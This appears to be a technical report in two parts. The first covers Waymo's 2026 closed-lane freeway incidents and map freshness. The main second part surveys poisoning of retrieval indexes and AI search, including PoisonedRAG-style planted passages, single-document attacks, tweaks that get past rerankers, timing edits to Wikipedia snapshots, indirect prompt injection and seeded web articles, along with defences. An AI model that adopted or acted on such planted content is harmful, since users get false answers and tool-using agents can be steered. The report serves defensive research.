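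A stale map explains the Bay Area events less well. If the map listed the lane as open, it was out of date while the cones stood there, as it would be during almost any temporary closure that nobody had recorded. That might explain why the cars planned to use the lane, but not why they kept going between the cones. To separate the possible causes, an investigator would need to know, for each car, what the map showed, what notices of roadworks Waymo had received, what the sensors detected and how the planner ranked what they detected.

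The June remedy didn't end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the recall documents, eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording could describe better recognition of cones or a way of routing cars around known closures, so again we can learn little from it about the map.

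California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted before the recall. From 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. It added that these incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

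The dates of the last events are uncertain. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the closure on Route 101 to 5 November, but the recall documents give 9 November for the last three cars. These may be two separate events. The dates matter because only an event after the software update of 6 November would count against it.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the two in California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on the state's freeways. The department has not set a date for their return.

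Waymo filed its recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Eleven events in about 40 days is worrying for a fleet that had just been recalled for the same problem, but nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

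A second recall on the same day dealt with directions from police officers at junctions. A collision led to this recall. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Even an up-to-date map could not have helped, because the officer gave the instruction only by gesture.

### Detecting that the map is wrong

A car that could reliably detect when its map was wrong could then rely on its sensors instead. Researchers call this task map change detection. The software receives the sensor data and the stored map and has to decide whether they still agree. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced an early public dataset for the task, with more than 1,000 recorded drives, over 200 of them in places where the road had changed.

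Du and colleagues used this dataset to test the system that merges maps from many vehicles. The system compares each stored element with the current camera images and sorts elements into matching, outdated and new. The test covered pedestrian crossings that had been added or removed.

| | Lambert and Hays (2021) | Du and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cases recognized | 40.0% | 48.9% |
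| Unchanged cases recognized | 68.2% | 66.0% |
| Average of the two | 54.1% | 57.4% |

A coin toss would average 50%. The newer system misses just over half of the changes and raises a false alarm in about a third of the unchanged cases. Du and colleagues describe its performance as robust, but these figures hardly support that.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table, because most roads haven't changed. If one place in 100 differs from the map, the system would raise about 69 false alarms for every correct one, so a car that braked at every alarm would almost always brake unnecessarily. An alarm raises the odds that the road has changed by a factor of only about 1.4 (48.9/34.0).

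Du and colleagues suggest that the alarms would be better used to collect suspicious places from many cars. Suppose that 100 cars pass the same crossing and the operator treats it as changed if at least 42 raise an alarm. If the cars' errors were independent, this rule would miss only about 7% of changed crossings and wrongly flag about 6% of unchanged ones. In practice the errors won't be independent, because worn paint or a row of parked vans causes the same error in one car after another.

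Pooling also takes time, so it suits a relocated crossing better than a lane that closes for one night. The first car to reach the cones can't use data from the 99 behind it. In the system's current version, merging many drives tends to outvote temporary changes, so they drop off the map. Du and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish lasting changes from passing obstructions.

These results are not a direct estimate of how a commercial robotaxi would perform. The system used only cameras, and cones on a freeway may be easier to recognize than a missing crossing, which the software must distinguish from one hidden by traffic. But the scores do show that combining a stored map with a camera doesn't automatically produce a usable warning.

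Real changes are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Du and colleagues trained their system by deleting random elements from correct maps and adding false ones. They didn't simulate shifted lane markings separately, reasoning that a shift amounts to removing one line and adding another. That may be adequate for drawing a map, but a planner needs to know that the lane has moved rather than ended.

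### Repairing the map from what cars see

After an error is found, a person or a program has to correct the entry. In *SceneEdited*, Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can do this from ordinary camera images. They took more than 800 scenes recorded along 73 km of road and edited the 3D maps, leaving the images unchanged. They deleted real objects, such as signs, buildings and overpasses, and inserted fictitious ones. This produced over 2,000 outdated maps with more than 23,000 changed objects.

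The software had to restore the correct map. Lin and colleagues gave it the exact location of every change in each image, so the test measured only how well it could repair the map when changes were detected perfectly.

The software removed obsolete objects accurately. Across 264 scenes, the typical distance between the points it removed and those it should have removed was 3 cm. Adding missing objects was much harder. Lin and colleagues tried three neural networks that reconstruct 3D shapes from images, and in the 218 scenes where all three produced a result, the typical error was between 11 and 12 m, far too large for an HD map. One network rebuilt the shape of a missing building well but put it in the wrong place, while another aligned its result well with the map but recovered only part of the building. Giving the networks more images tended to make the results worse.

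Better software still can't detect that something has gone unless the place where it stood is in a camera's view. When a crew demolishes a tall building, the upper floors may stay in the map because no camera on a car points that high. That error hardly matters for driving, but a barrier that has been removed may also stay in the map if a lorry hid the spot each time a car went past.

An operator could let the fleet delete obsolete objects from the map with fairly light checks, but adding new ones would still require a survey vehicle or a person, at least with the methods in this test. This difference matters for safety because a new barrier is missing from the map until it is added.

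Lin and colleagues measured the geometry of the repaired map, and Du and colleagues measured map quality, change detection and positioning. Neither group measured the effect on driving, such as how many wrong predictions or unsafe paths result from a given map error. Researchers could test this by replaying the same recorded drives with a current and an outdated map and comparing the paths that the planner chooses. Without such a measurement, it is hard to say whether a developer should spend additional money on fresher maps or on better recognition of cones.

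### Detailed maps or maps built on the fly

Some engineers would avoid the problem by having the car draw its own map as it drives. In this approach, called online mapping, a neural network turns the current camera images into a local map of lane lines, road edges and crossings several times a second, so no stored map can go out of date.

The best argument for this approach is that it removes failures caused by outdated maps. A car can recognise a closed lane the first time it sees it, without waiting for a survey or a supplier's update. The method also works on unmapped roads and needs no staff to maintain a map. Errors, whether caused by roadworks or tampering, tend to affect one car at one moment, whereas an error in a shared map can affect every car that uses it.

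A stored map made on earlier drives can fill gaps in what a car can see. It also records what should be there, and without that record a car can't notice that a stop sign is missing. Du and colleagues therefore propose two levels of automation. On a first visit, the car would offer basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking. It would attempt dense city traffic and unprotected left turns only where earlier drives had produced a map.

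Their experiment gives an idea of how much a memory of earlier drives can add. They scored maps from 0 to 100 for how completely and correctly the maps showed lane dividers, road edges and crossings, accepting errors of 0.5 to 1.5 m. The best system without this memory scored 39.9 on straight roads and 28.0 at turns. Their system scored 57.6 and 55.4 after three passes over the same places. Most of the gain on straight roads came from lane dividers, where the score rose from 44.6 to 84.3. For crossings it rose only from 35.7 to 40.9.

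This comparison somewhat favours stored maps. Du and colleagues added random errors to the car's position, typically 0.75 m sideways and 1.5 m lengthwise, which considerably lowered the other methods' scores. But an error in global position matters little to a car that draws a map for immediate use, because it needs only the lane's position relative to itself. The sample was also small, with 15 groups of overlapping drives.

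Waymo's freeway events don't settle the dispute. Supporters of online mapping can point out that Waymo, one of the most experienced map-makers in the industry, still sent cars into closed lanes. But Waymo says some of those cars may not have recognized the construction zone, and a car without a stored map would have relied entirely on that recognition. On this evidence, dropping the map would not have improved the outcome, though adding the planned closures in Phoenix to it might have helped.

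The strongest design probably uses both the map and the sensors, and slows the car when either gives a warning. Suppose the map lacks one closure in five and the sensors miss one in 20. If the two fail independently, the car gets no warning at only one closure in 100. But the failures may not be independent. A crew that closes a lane at short notice at night may neither report the work nor put out enough cones, in which case both warnings fail.

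### An expiry date for the map

GM disables Super Cruise if a car's map goes seven months without an update. This rule works well against one failure, a car that has stopped receiving updates, perhaps because its data connection has broken. Without it, such a car could go on offering hands-free driving for years with an outdated map.

But the timer doesn't account for how old the data were on arrival. If the supplier had scanned a road a year before the release, the entry would be 19 months old when the rule took effect. Seven months is also a long time to keep using a map. On the 20-segment route from the freshness example, a map that was perfect at release would have only a 31% chance of still being entirely correct by then.

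A shorter limit would reduce this risk, but it would also disable the system for more drivers who park in garages without reception, including many whose local roads haven't changed. It wouldn't catch errors in the newest version either, because a map that arrived this morning passes the test even if it has a lane in the wrong place.

No limit measured in months can help with a lane that a crew closes tonight, either. To handle such a closure, Super Cruise depends on current roadworks data, its sensors and a driver who is still watching the road.

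## How planted documents corrupt a retrieval index

A RAG system usually can't observe the facts directly, so anyone who can add a document to its index may be able to change its answers.

### The two conditions

A planted document must first enter the top-k. The model must then adopt its claim, even if other retrieved documents or the model's own training contradict it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the attacker's goal formally. The attacker chooses M questions Qᵢ and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then looks for a set Γ of texts to plant that maximizes

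(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM( Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) ) = Rᵢ ]

Here D is the original collection, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the k texts the system retrieves for question i once the planted texts are in the index. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of questions on which the attack succeeds.

For one question and one planted document, the chance of success is

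P(success) = P(in top-k) × P(adopted | in top-k) + P(not in top-k) × b

where b is the chance that the system would have given the false answer anyway. If b is small, success is roughly the product of the first two probabilities. A document that reaches the top-k 90% of the time, and convinces the model 80% of the time when it does, succeeds about 72% of the time. A defender therefore needs to make only one of the two factors small.

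b isn't always negligible. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 replies from a small Llama 3 model before they had planted anything. Some published success rates therefore include mistakes that the model would have made without an attacker.

The two conditions can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by putting the question in front of a short passage that asserts the false answer. They tested the two parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with an index built from Wikipedia. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts each time.

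| What the attacker planted | Planted texts that reached the top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false claim | 96% | 97% |

In the middle row, success is higher than the share of texts retrieved because one text out of five can be enough. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles, the false claim alone reached the top five 99% of the time and always succeeded. Some claims are similar enough to the question to meet both conditions without any trick.

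### Five texts among millions

Most later work starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. They tested it on three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, choosing 100 questions from each. The attacker couldn't see the index, the retriever or the answering model. A language model wrote the planted passages of about 30 words each, averaging fewer than three attempts per passage.

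With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. GPT-4 was almost as vulnerable, with attack success rates of 97%, 93% and 92% on the same datasets. Giving the attacker full access to the retriever hardly changed the results.

The model was given only five texts per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of those were planted. It had almost no genuine text to contradict the false answer, so its error is less surprising than the size of the index suggests. Five planted texts are a tiny share of the 2.7 million in the index, but that share did not affect the answer.

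### Attacks with a single document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argued that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved results. Its attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one planted document per question. The document presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. This exploits models' difficulty with old and new versions of the same fact, and it is hard to block because a genuine correction has the same form.

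The objection now looks too strong. When Dahal and Xiong planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. With five passages per question, it appeared in 96 and 92. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the model in those tests, did hardly better on HotpotQA, giving the false answer in 57 replies with one passage and 95 with five.

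Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieved 50 documents per question, at most five of them planted. GPT-3.5 still gave the planted false answer 67% of the time on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS MARCO. Many of the other documents probably didn't contain the correct answer, so we can't tell from these results how the model answers when several documents clearly support each answer.

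*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the most recent single-document attack. The planted document gives an invented account of why experts abandoned the old answer. Against four models with four to eight billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. But Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. A planted document competes with far fewer passages in an index of 120 than in one of 2.7 million, so these figures mainly measure how well the document persuades the models.

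### Systems with a reranker

Many commercial systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the list. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks on 500 questions from Natural Questions, using two rerankers and Llama 3 as the answering model.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
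|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| An instruction to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| The false claim alone | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

The rerankers also improved accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% and 41.4%, which makes them easy to recommend. But the protection may be weaker with an off-the-shelf reranker. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on genuine documents from the same field, and they added the question to every candidate so that containing it gave planted documents no advantage.

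The plain false claim, in the last row of the table, started with the lowest success rate and lost the least to reranking. The rerankers pushed down oddly constructed text but could not detect which fluent paragraphs were false. Yang and colleagues then built an attack that exploits this weakness. It starts with a well-written false paragraph and, if the attacker has a copy of the reranker, changes about 1% of the characters to raise the paragraph's score. They report that the attack remains effective with a single planted document.

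### What the success rates measure

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. Zou and colleagues checked this rule by hand and found it reasonable for undefended systems. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 97% by text matching and 92% by human judgement.

The rule fails when a defence makes the model mention the false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong had a second language model judge whether each reply endorsed the claim. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, text matching counted 60 successes both with and without a defence called TrustRAG, so the defence looked useless. The judge counted 35 without it and 11 with it. The judge gave no clear verdict on another nine or ten replies in each case, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the defence clearly had an effect. The judge's lower counts also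 mean that a single passage is less powerful than the text-matching figures suggest.

Benchmarks that run many attacks against many defences make them easier to compare. One of them, RSB, covers 13 attacks and seven defences. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it combines five standard question sets and adds larger versions with more correct texts and more distractors. The larger versions matter because an attack that succeeds against one correct passage may fail against six. In the review's comparison, most of the 13 attacks still lowered accuracy sharply on undefended systems.

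The models in the 2026 studies were mostly small or several years old, and current frontier models may resist more of these attacks. They can recognize when a planted passage contradicts something they learned in training, but this doesn't help with questions about a company's refund policy or last week's software release, which are the kind people build RAG systems to answer.

### False claims and embedded instructions

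A planted document can also contain instructions for the model, such as sending the user's search history to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from a document the model reads rather than from the user.

A planted false claim corrupts an answer, while a planted instruction can make a system with access to email, files or payments take an action. Instructions are easier to spot because reference texts rarely contain commands to ignore earlier instructions. The rerankers in Yang and colleagues' test removed nearly all the planted instructions.

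Injected commands and false information also need different remedies. A model that never obeyed instructions found in documents would be immune to injection but would still treat a false dosage as true. Xu and colleagues point out that training a model to resist injected commands doesn't keep false documents out of the index. Some planted documents are designed only to make the system refuse to answer.

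### One question or a whole topic

PoisonedRAG attacks questions that the attacker knows in advance. Covering 100 questions at five texts each takes 500 texts, and users may still ask a question that the attacker didn't foresee. An attacker who wants to change what a system says about a company or a medicine aims instead to maximize average success over all the questions that people are likely to ask about it.

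In such attacks, the attacker estimates the likely questions, groups similar ones and plants texts that rank well for a whole group. A text close to many questions is usually less close to any one of them than a text written for that question alone. The attack is therefore less likely to succeed on each question, but it can reach questions that nobody has asked yet.

Defenders have paid little attention to attacks that steer answers across a whole subject. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 31 had broad aims, a category in which they include extracting unknown records from an index as well as steering answers. Only two of 56 defence papers and one of 15 evaluations dealt with such aims. Checking each answer separately may not be enough to detect steering, since every answer can look reasonable while all of them lean the same way. An operator would have to compare answers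 to many questions about the same subject.

### Who can write to the index

All these success rates assume the attacker has already placed a document in the index. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any real system would allow that. The overall risk therefore depends on a third factor, the chance of getting write access, which varies much more between systems than the other two.

For a company wiki, the obvious attackers are employees and anyone who has stolen an employee's password. This group is small, and the wiki's edit history usually shows which account made a change. But many companies also index support tickets, incoming emails and shared folders. If a customer's email goes into the same index as the official policy, the customer can add text to that index without breaking into anything.

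More people can write to a documentation service for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), which collects the manuals of many software libraries and supplies them on request. Anyone who maintains one of those libraries can change what the agent reads, and so can anyone who persuades a maintainer to accept an edit. If the service accepts public submissions, an attacker can also register their own library. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that steer code generation through poisoned examples, documentation or software dependencies.

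Distinguishing claims from instructions is less useful here because an agent may act on a claim. If a manual page says a program requires a certain package, an agent that believes the page may install the package. A shared service can also deliver the same page to thousands of users.

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker can get around them when a system reads a periodic snapshot. The snapshot process copies articles at times an outsider can predict, so the attacker can insert false text just before the copy. The snapshot keeps the false version even after volunteers correct the live article.

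If an edit to Wikipedia survives for 30 minutes and the operator takes a new snapshot every 30 days, an edit made at a random moment has a 1 in 1,440 chance of being live when the snapshot is taken. An edit made just before the snapshot is almost certain to be included, and it then stays in the index for a month. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate, from Carlini and colleagues' work on training data, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A retrieval index built from the same snapshot as the training data would contain the same edits.

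A system that reads the live article would show the false version for only half an hour, but it would also show every other edit that the volunteers hadn't yet checked. If a system searches the open web, the attacker can simply publish a page.

### Filtering out suspicious documents

The simplest defence, a sentence in the prompt warning the model about unreliable documents, made things worse in Dahal and Xiong's test. With one planted passage, the share of replies that endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They tested only one such warning, and the reason for the increase isn't clear.

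A filter removes suspicious documents before the model reads them. Some filters use retrieval scores, because a planted document often scores far above the rest. Dahal and Xiong found that two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted passage. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were planted and had similar scores.

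Other filters check the text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that many of these detect quirks of the test passages. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted passages that contained the exact target question, and five more used passages recognizable by their length or repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of PoisonedRAG's passages, the system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard, a published filter, missed rose from 19% to 76%.

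An attacker can make this change in seconds, so the higher figure better indicates how RAGuard would perform in practice. Kumar and Sahaym also built their own filter, and an attacker who knew how it worked got 98% of planted documents past it.

Filters also remove legitimate documents, and 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many were removed at their recommended setting. Kumar and Sahaym measured these removals for several filters, along with the time each filter took on an ordinary processor.

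| Filter | Honest documents removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for near-duplicates | 3.9% | 0.0004 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Looks for contradictions between documents | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

Planted documents are presumably rare in most indexes, so nearly everything a filter removes is legitimate. Losing a quarter of the evidence on every question is a large sacrifice for protection against an attack that may never happen.

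Bin Munir and colleagues combined several filters in TRIS. The first groups the retrieved documents using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The next removes documents that open with a near-copy of the question. On Natural Questions, these filters cut attack success from 67% to 3% and added about 12 milliseconds, but success rose to 32% when the attacker paraphrased the question. A third filter, which uses a language model to check each document against the model's existing knowledge, lowered that to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. On HotpotQA, accuracy was still 16 points lower than without an attack, partly because the filters discarded legitimate documents needed for the answer.

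The third check also has trouble when the model's own knowledge is out of date, because a correct new document then contradicts it. TRIS is designed to keep documents that show evidence of a legitimate update, but CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG imitate that evidence.

### Comparing documents for agreement

A defender can instead compare the retrieved documents with one another. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question into a separate model, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document shifts the model's internal state. Documents that support the same answer should cause similar shifts, so the system finds the centre of the majority's shifts and discards documents whose shifts are far from it. It keeps at most half of the retrieved set, rounded up. For k documents, this takes k + 1 extra passes through the separate model.

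Quan and colleagues prove that the method keeps only honest documents if planted documents make up less than half of those retrieved, the honest ones cluster together, and the planted ones lie clearly apart from them. The last two conditions depend on how one particular model represents text, and an operator can't easily confirm them for a new question.

The filter could also discard correct information. If an index holds many old editions of a policy and one new one, the filter would remove the new edition as an outlier.

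*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that finds the words that most influence a model's answer and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across several retrieved documents. Such words recur when, for example, an attacker plants five passages with the same false answer. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the models tested, and it often identified the false answer too.

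Honest documents also agree when a fact is well established. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions and on 39% of those where at least three honest passages clearly supported the answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models, but the problem is fundamental. RAGSentinel treats agreement as evidence of honesty, while TRACE treats it as evidence of an attack. Both can be right, because agreement is weak evidence unless the documents come from independent sources. TRACE is also poorly suited to detecting single-document attacks, which produce no repetition.

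In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to find new evidence. Their system gets a candidate answer from each retrieved document, then searches again for documents about each candidate, excluding the documents it started from. This requires extra searches and model calls. The second search also uses the same index, so it can return planted documents too.

### Answering separately and voting

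*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits how much influence any one document can have. The model answers from each document separately, and the system combines the answers. In the simplest version, for multiple-choice questions, the most common answer wins, so a planted document can corrupt only one vote, however persuasive it is.

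Suppose the system retrieves ten documents. Seven support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer, and the model abstains on the other two because they contain nothing useful. An attacker then replaces documents that support the right answer with planted ones that support the same wrong answer.

| Supporting documents replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
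| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

Each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by two. The right answer survives two replacements, and three produce a tie. In general, with S supporting votes and W votes for the strongest wrong answer, the right answer stands as long as the number of replaced documents r satisfies

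S − r > W + r, or r < (S − W)/2

Xiang and colleagues state that if the leading answer is ahead by more votes among the untouched documents than there are planted documents, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. After two replacements, the untouched votes are 5 to 1, and the lead of four is greater than the number of planted documents. After three, they are 4 to 1, and the lead of three only equals the number of planted documents, so it isn't enough.

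The example is the worst case for the defender. A newly planted document normally displaces the lowest-ranked one, which may be one of the two that contain no answer. If the attacker's first two documents displace those, the attacker needs four in total to force a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG handles them by counting keywords or by combining the model's predictions word by word. With one planted document among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. These guarantees hold whatever text the planted document contains. When they tested actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell to 15% or less.

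The system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG and lost little accuracy on most questions. It works much less well on questions that need facts from two documents, because no single document is enough to answer them. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version on HotpotQA at a strict setting, the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

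The guarantee disappears once the attacker supplies half or more of the retrieved documents. With five planted documents out of ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee nothing. A better way of counting wouldn't help, because without other knowledge of the subject, even a person couldn't tell seven honest documents and three false ones from three honest and seven false. PoisonedRAG's standard test is far beyond this limit, since almost all the retrieved texts are planted.

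Retrieving more documents helps only if the index contains more genuine documents on the question. An encyclopedia may state a fact in a dozen articles, but a company usually states its refund policy once. If one document supports the correct answer and nine don't address the question, a single planted document is enough to tie the vote. Voting also favors the majority answer, so if seven of the ten documents are stale, the system will reliably give the stale answer.

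### Provenance controls

Voting by document gives an attacker one vote for each planted document. If the index records who supplied each document, the system can count one vote per source instead. If the three planted documents in the example all came from one account and the others each had a different author, the result would be 4 to 2 instead of a tie.

Provenance controls also include restricting who can add documents, requiring a second person to approve changes and ranking official pages above emails. They are probably the best protection for a company's own index, because they don't require the system to judge whether a fluent paragraph is true. But they have received little research. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that plant content in the collection, but only four on defences that act mainly on the collection itself.

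The burden falls mostly on people, who have to review changes and decide which sources to trust. Review delays updates, and so does holding back new entries until others have had time to check them. Strict rules also exclude useful material, such as a support worker's note that the official manual is wrong.

Knowing where a document came from does not establish that it is correct. An attacker who steals an account also gains the trust others place in its owner, and one person can open several accounts unless the organization verifies identities. Counting by source offers much less protection on the open web, where almost anyone can register a new domain.

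### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some planted documents will get past all of these defences. When a user reports a false answer, the operator needs to find the document behind it. The simplest method is to remove retrieved documents and run the question again. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, Dahal and Xiong found 90 questions where the false answer appeared only after the attack. Removing all the planted passages eliminated the false answer in 87 of them.

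An operator who removes retrieved passages one at a time may not find the planted ones. If several planted passages can each produce the false answer alone, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears harmless. It is better to give the model one passage at a time and see which ones lead to the false answer. In 91 of 92 successful attacks, at least one planted passage could produce the false answer without the others.

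A tool called RAGForensics automates the search by asking a language model about each suspect document. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it detected 85–99% of poisoned cases and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. It needs the false answer as input, so it can't help until somebody has noticed the error. By then, other users may have received the same answer and acted on it.

Tracing also requires the operator to have stored the documents that the system retrieved for each answer, in the version the model read, because the current index may no longer contain them. These records take up space and may include users' private questions, but they show who else received an answer based on the planted document. After deleting that document from the index, the operator has to correct or block it at the source, or the next refresh will bring it back.

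## How published pages steer AI search

An attacker without access to a private index can still influence AI search through a published page that the service cites in its answers.

Many people now see AI-written answers without asking for them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google's responses to 11,500 queries. Google displayed an AI-written summary above the ordinary results for 51.5% of the representative queries from real users.

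### Sites that almost anyone can publish on

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this route on live services, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. To find out which sites the services cite, they first put 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions to ten of them in March 2026: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

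A small number of sites received a large share of the citations. The top 20 sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Reddit was the most cited site on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. Some services also favoured their owner's sites. Wenxin, which belongs to Baidu, gave Baidu's sites 24.4% of its citations, about 14 times the share they got from the other services.

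Ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites that a typical service cited most. To test how hard publishing was, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms and post up to 20 harmless articles from each account. On 15 platforms, the barriers to both registering and posting were low or medium, and 18 platforms published posts within minutes or with no visible review. GitHub and LinkedIn required only an email address. Reddit was stricter because moderators delete many posts and new accounts must first earn points from other users. Yahoo accepted articles only from media partners.

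Control over these answers is therefore split between the platforms that host posts and the AI services that cite them. A platform such as LinkedIn checks posts against its own rules, which weren't written to judge evidence for another company's search engine. The AI service chooses which posts to use as evidence but doesn't control who may post. Looking for machine-written text doesn't help much either, because AI services already cite a lot of it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that AI had written about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment.

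### An invented concept with traceable markers

Normally nobody can tell whether an answer changed because of one particular page, so Liu and colleagues published articles containing claims that existed nowhere else. They invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a technique for spacecraft fuel tanks, and made up an institute, a report number and a 94.7% improvement to go with it. If one of these names or figures turned up in an answer, it almost certainly came from the planted articles.

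Before publishing, the researchers asked all ten services about the concept. They required that fewer than 5% of the services give a substantive answer, which with ten services means none. They also used two other topics, a fictitious ergonomic keyboard and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The web was already full of opinions on that debate, so only the markers were new.

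For each service, the researchers picked the most-cited site where they could publish. Several services shared a site, so there were nine sites in total. Each site got one article per topic, which made 27 articles. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them, adding subheadings, questions and answers, statistics and quotations. They then asked every service the same five questions on each topic once a day for a week, and recorded whether each answer cited a planted page and whether it contained a marker.

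Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept within seven days. DeepSeek and Qwen didn't.

| | Answers counted | Cited a planted page | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three topics, whole week | 1,004 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Invented concept, after first citation | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product, after first citation | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion topic, after first citation | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

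The top row can't be compared directly with the others because it includes every answer from the week, even those from services that never cited a planted page. In the other rows, the count for each service starts on the day it first cited a planted page on that topic, and services that never did are excluded. Yuanbao's citation rate for the invented concept is 100% on this basis, but from only five answers. The same 176 answers cite a planted page either way, which is 17.5% of all 1,004 answers and 47% of the 375 in the lower three rows.

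The lower rows also understate the difference between topics. Seven of the ten services never cited the opinion articles, and these rows leave out their many failures to do so. If each topic had about a third of the 1,004 answers, the whole-week citation rates would be roughly 39% for the invented concept, 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion topic. Services would then have cited the concept about eight times as often as the opinion articles, compared with about three times in the table.

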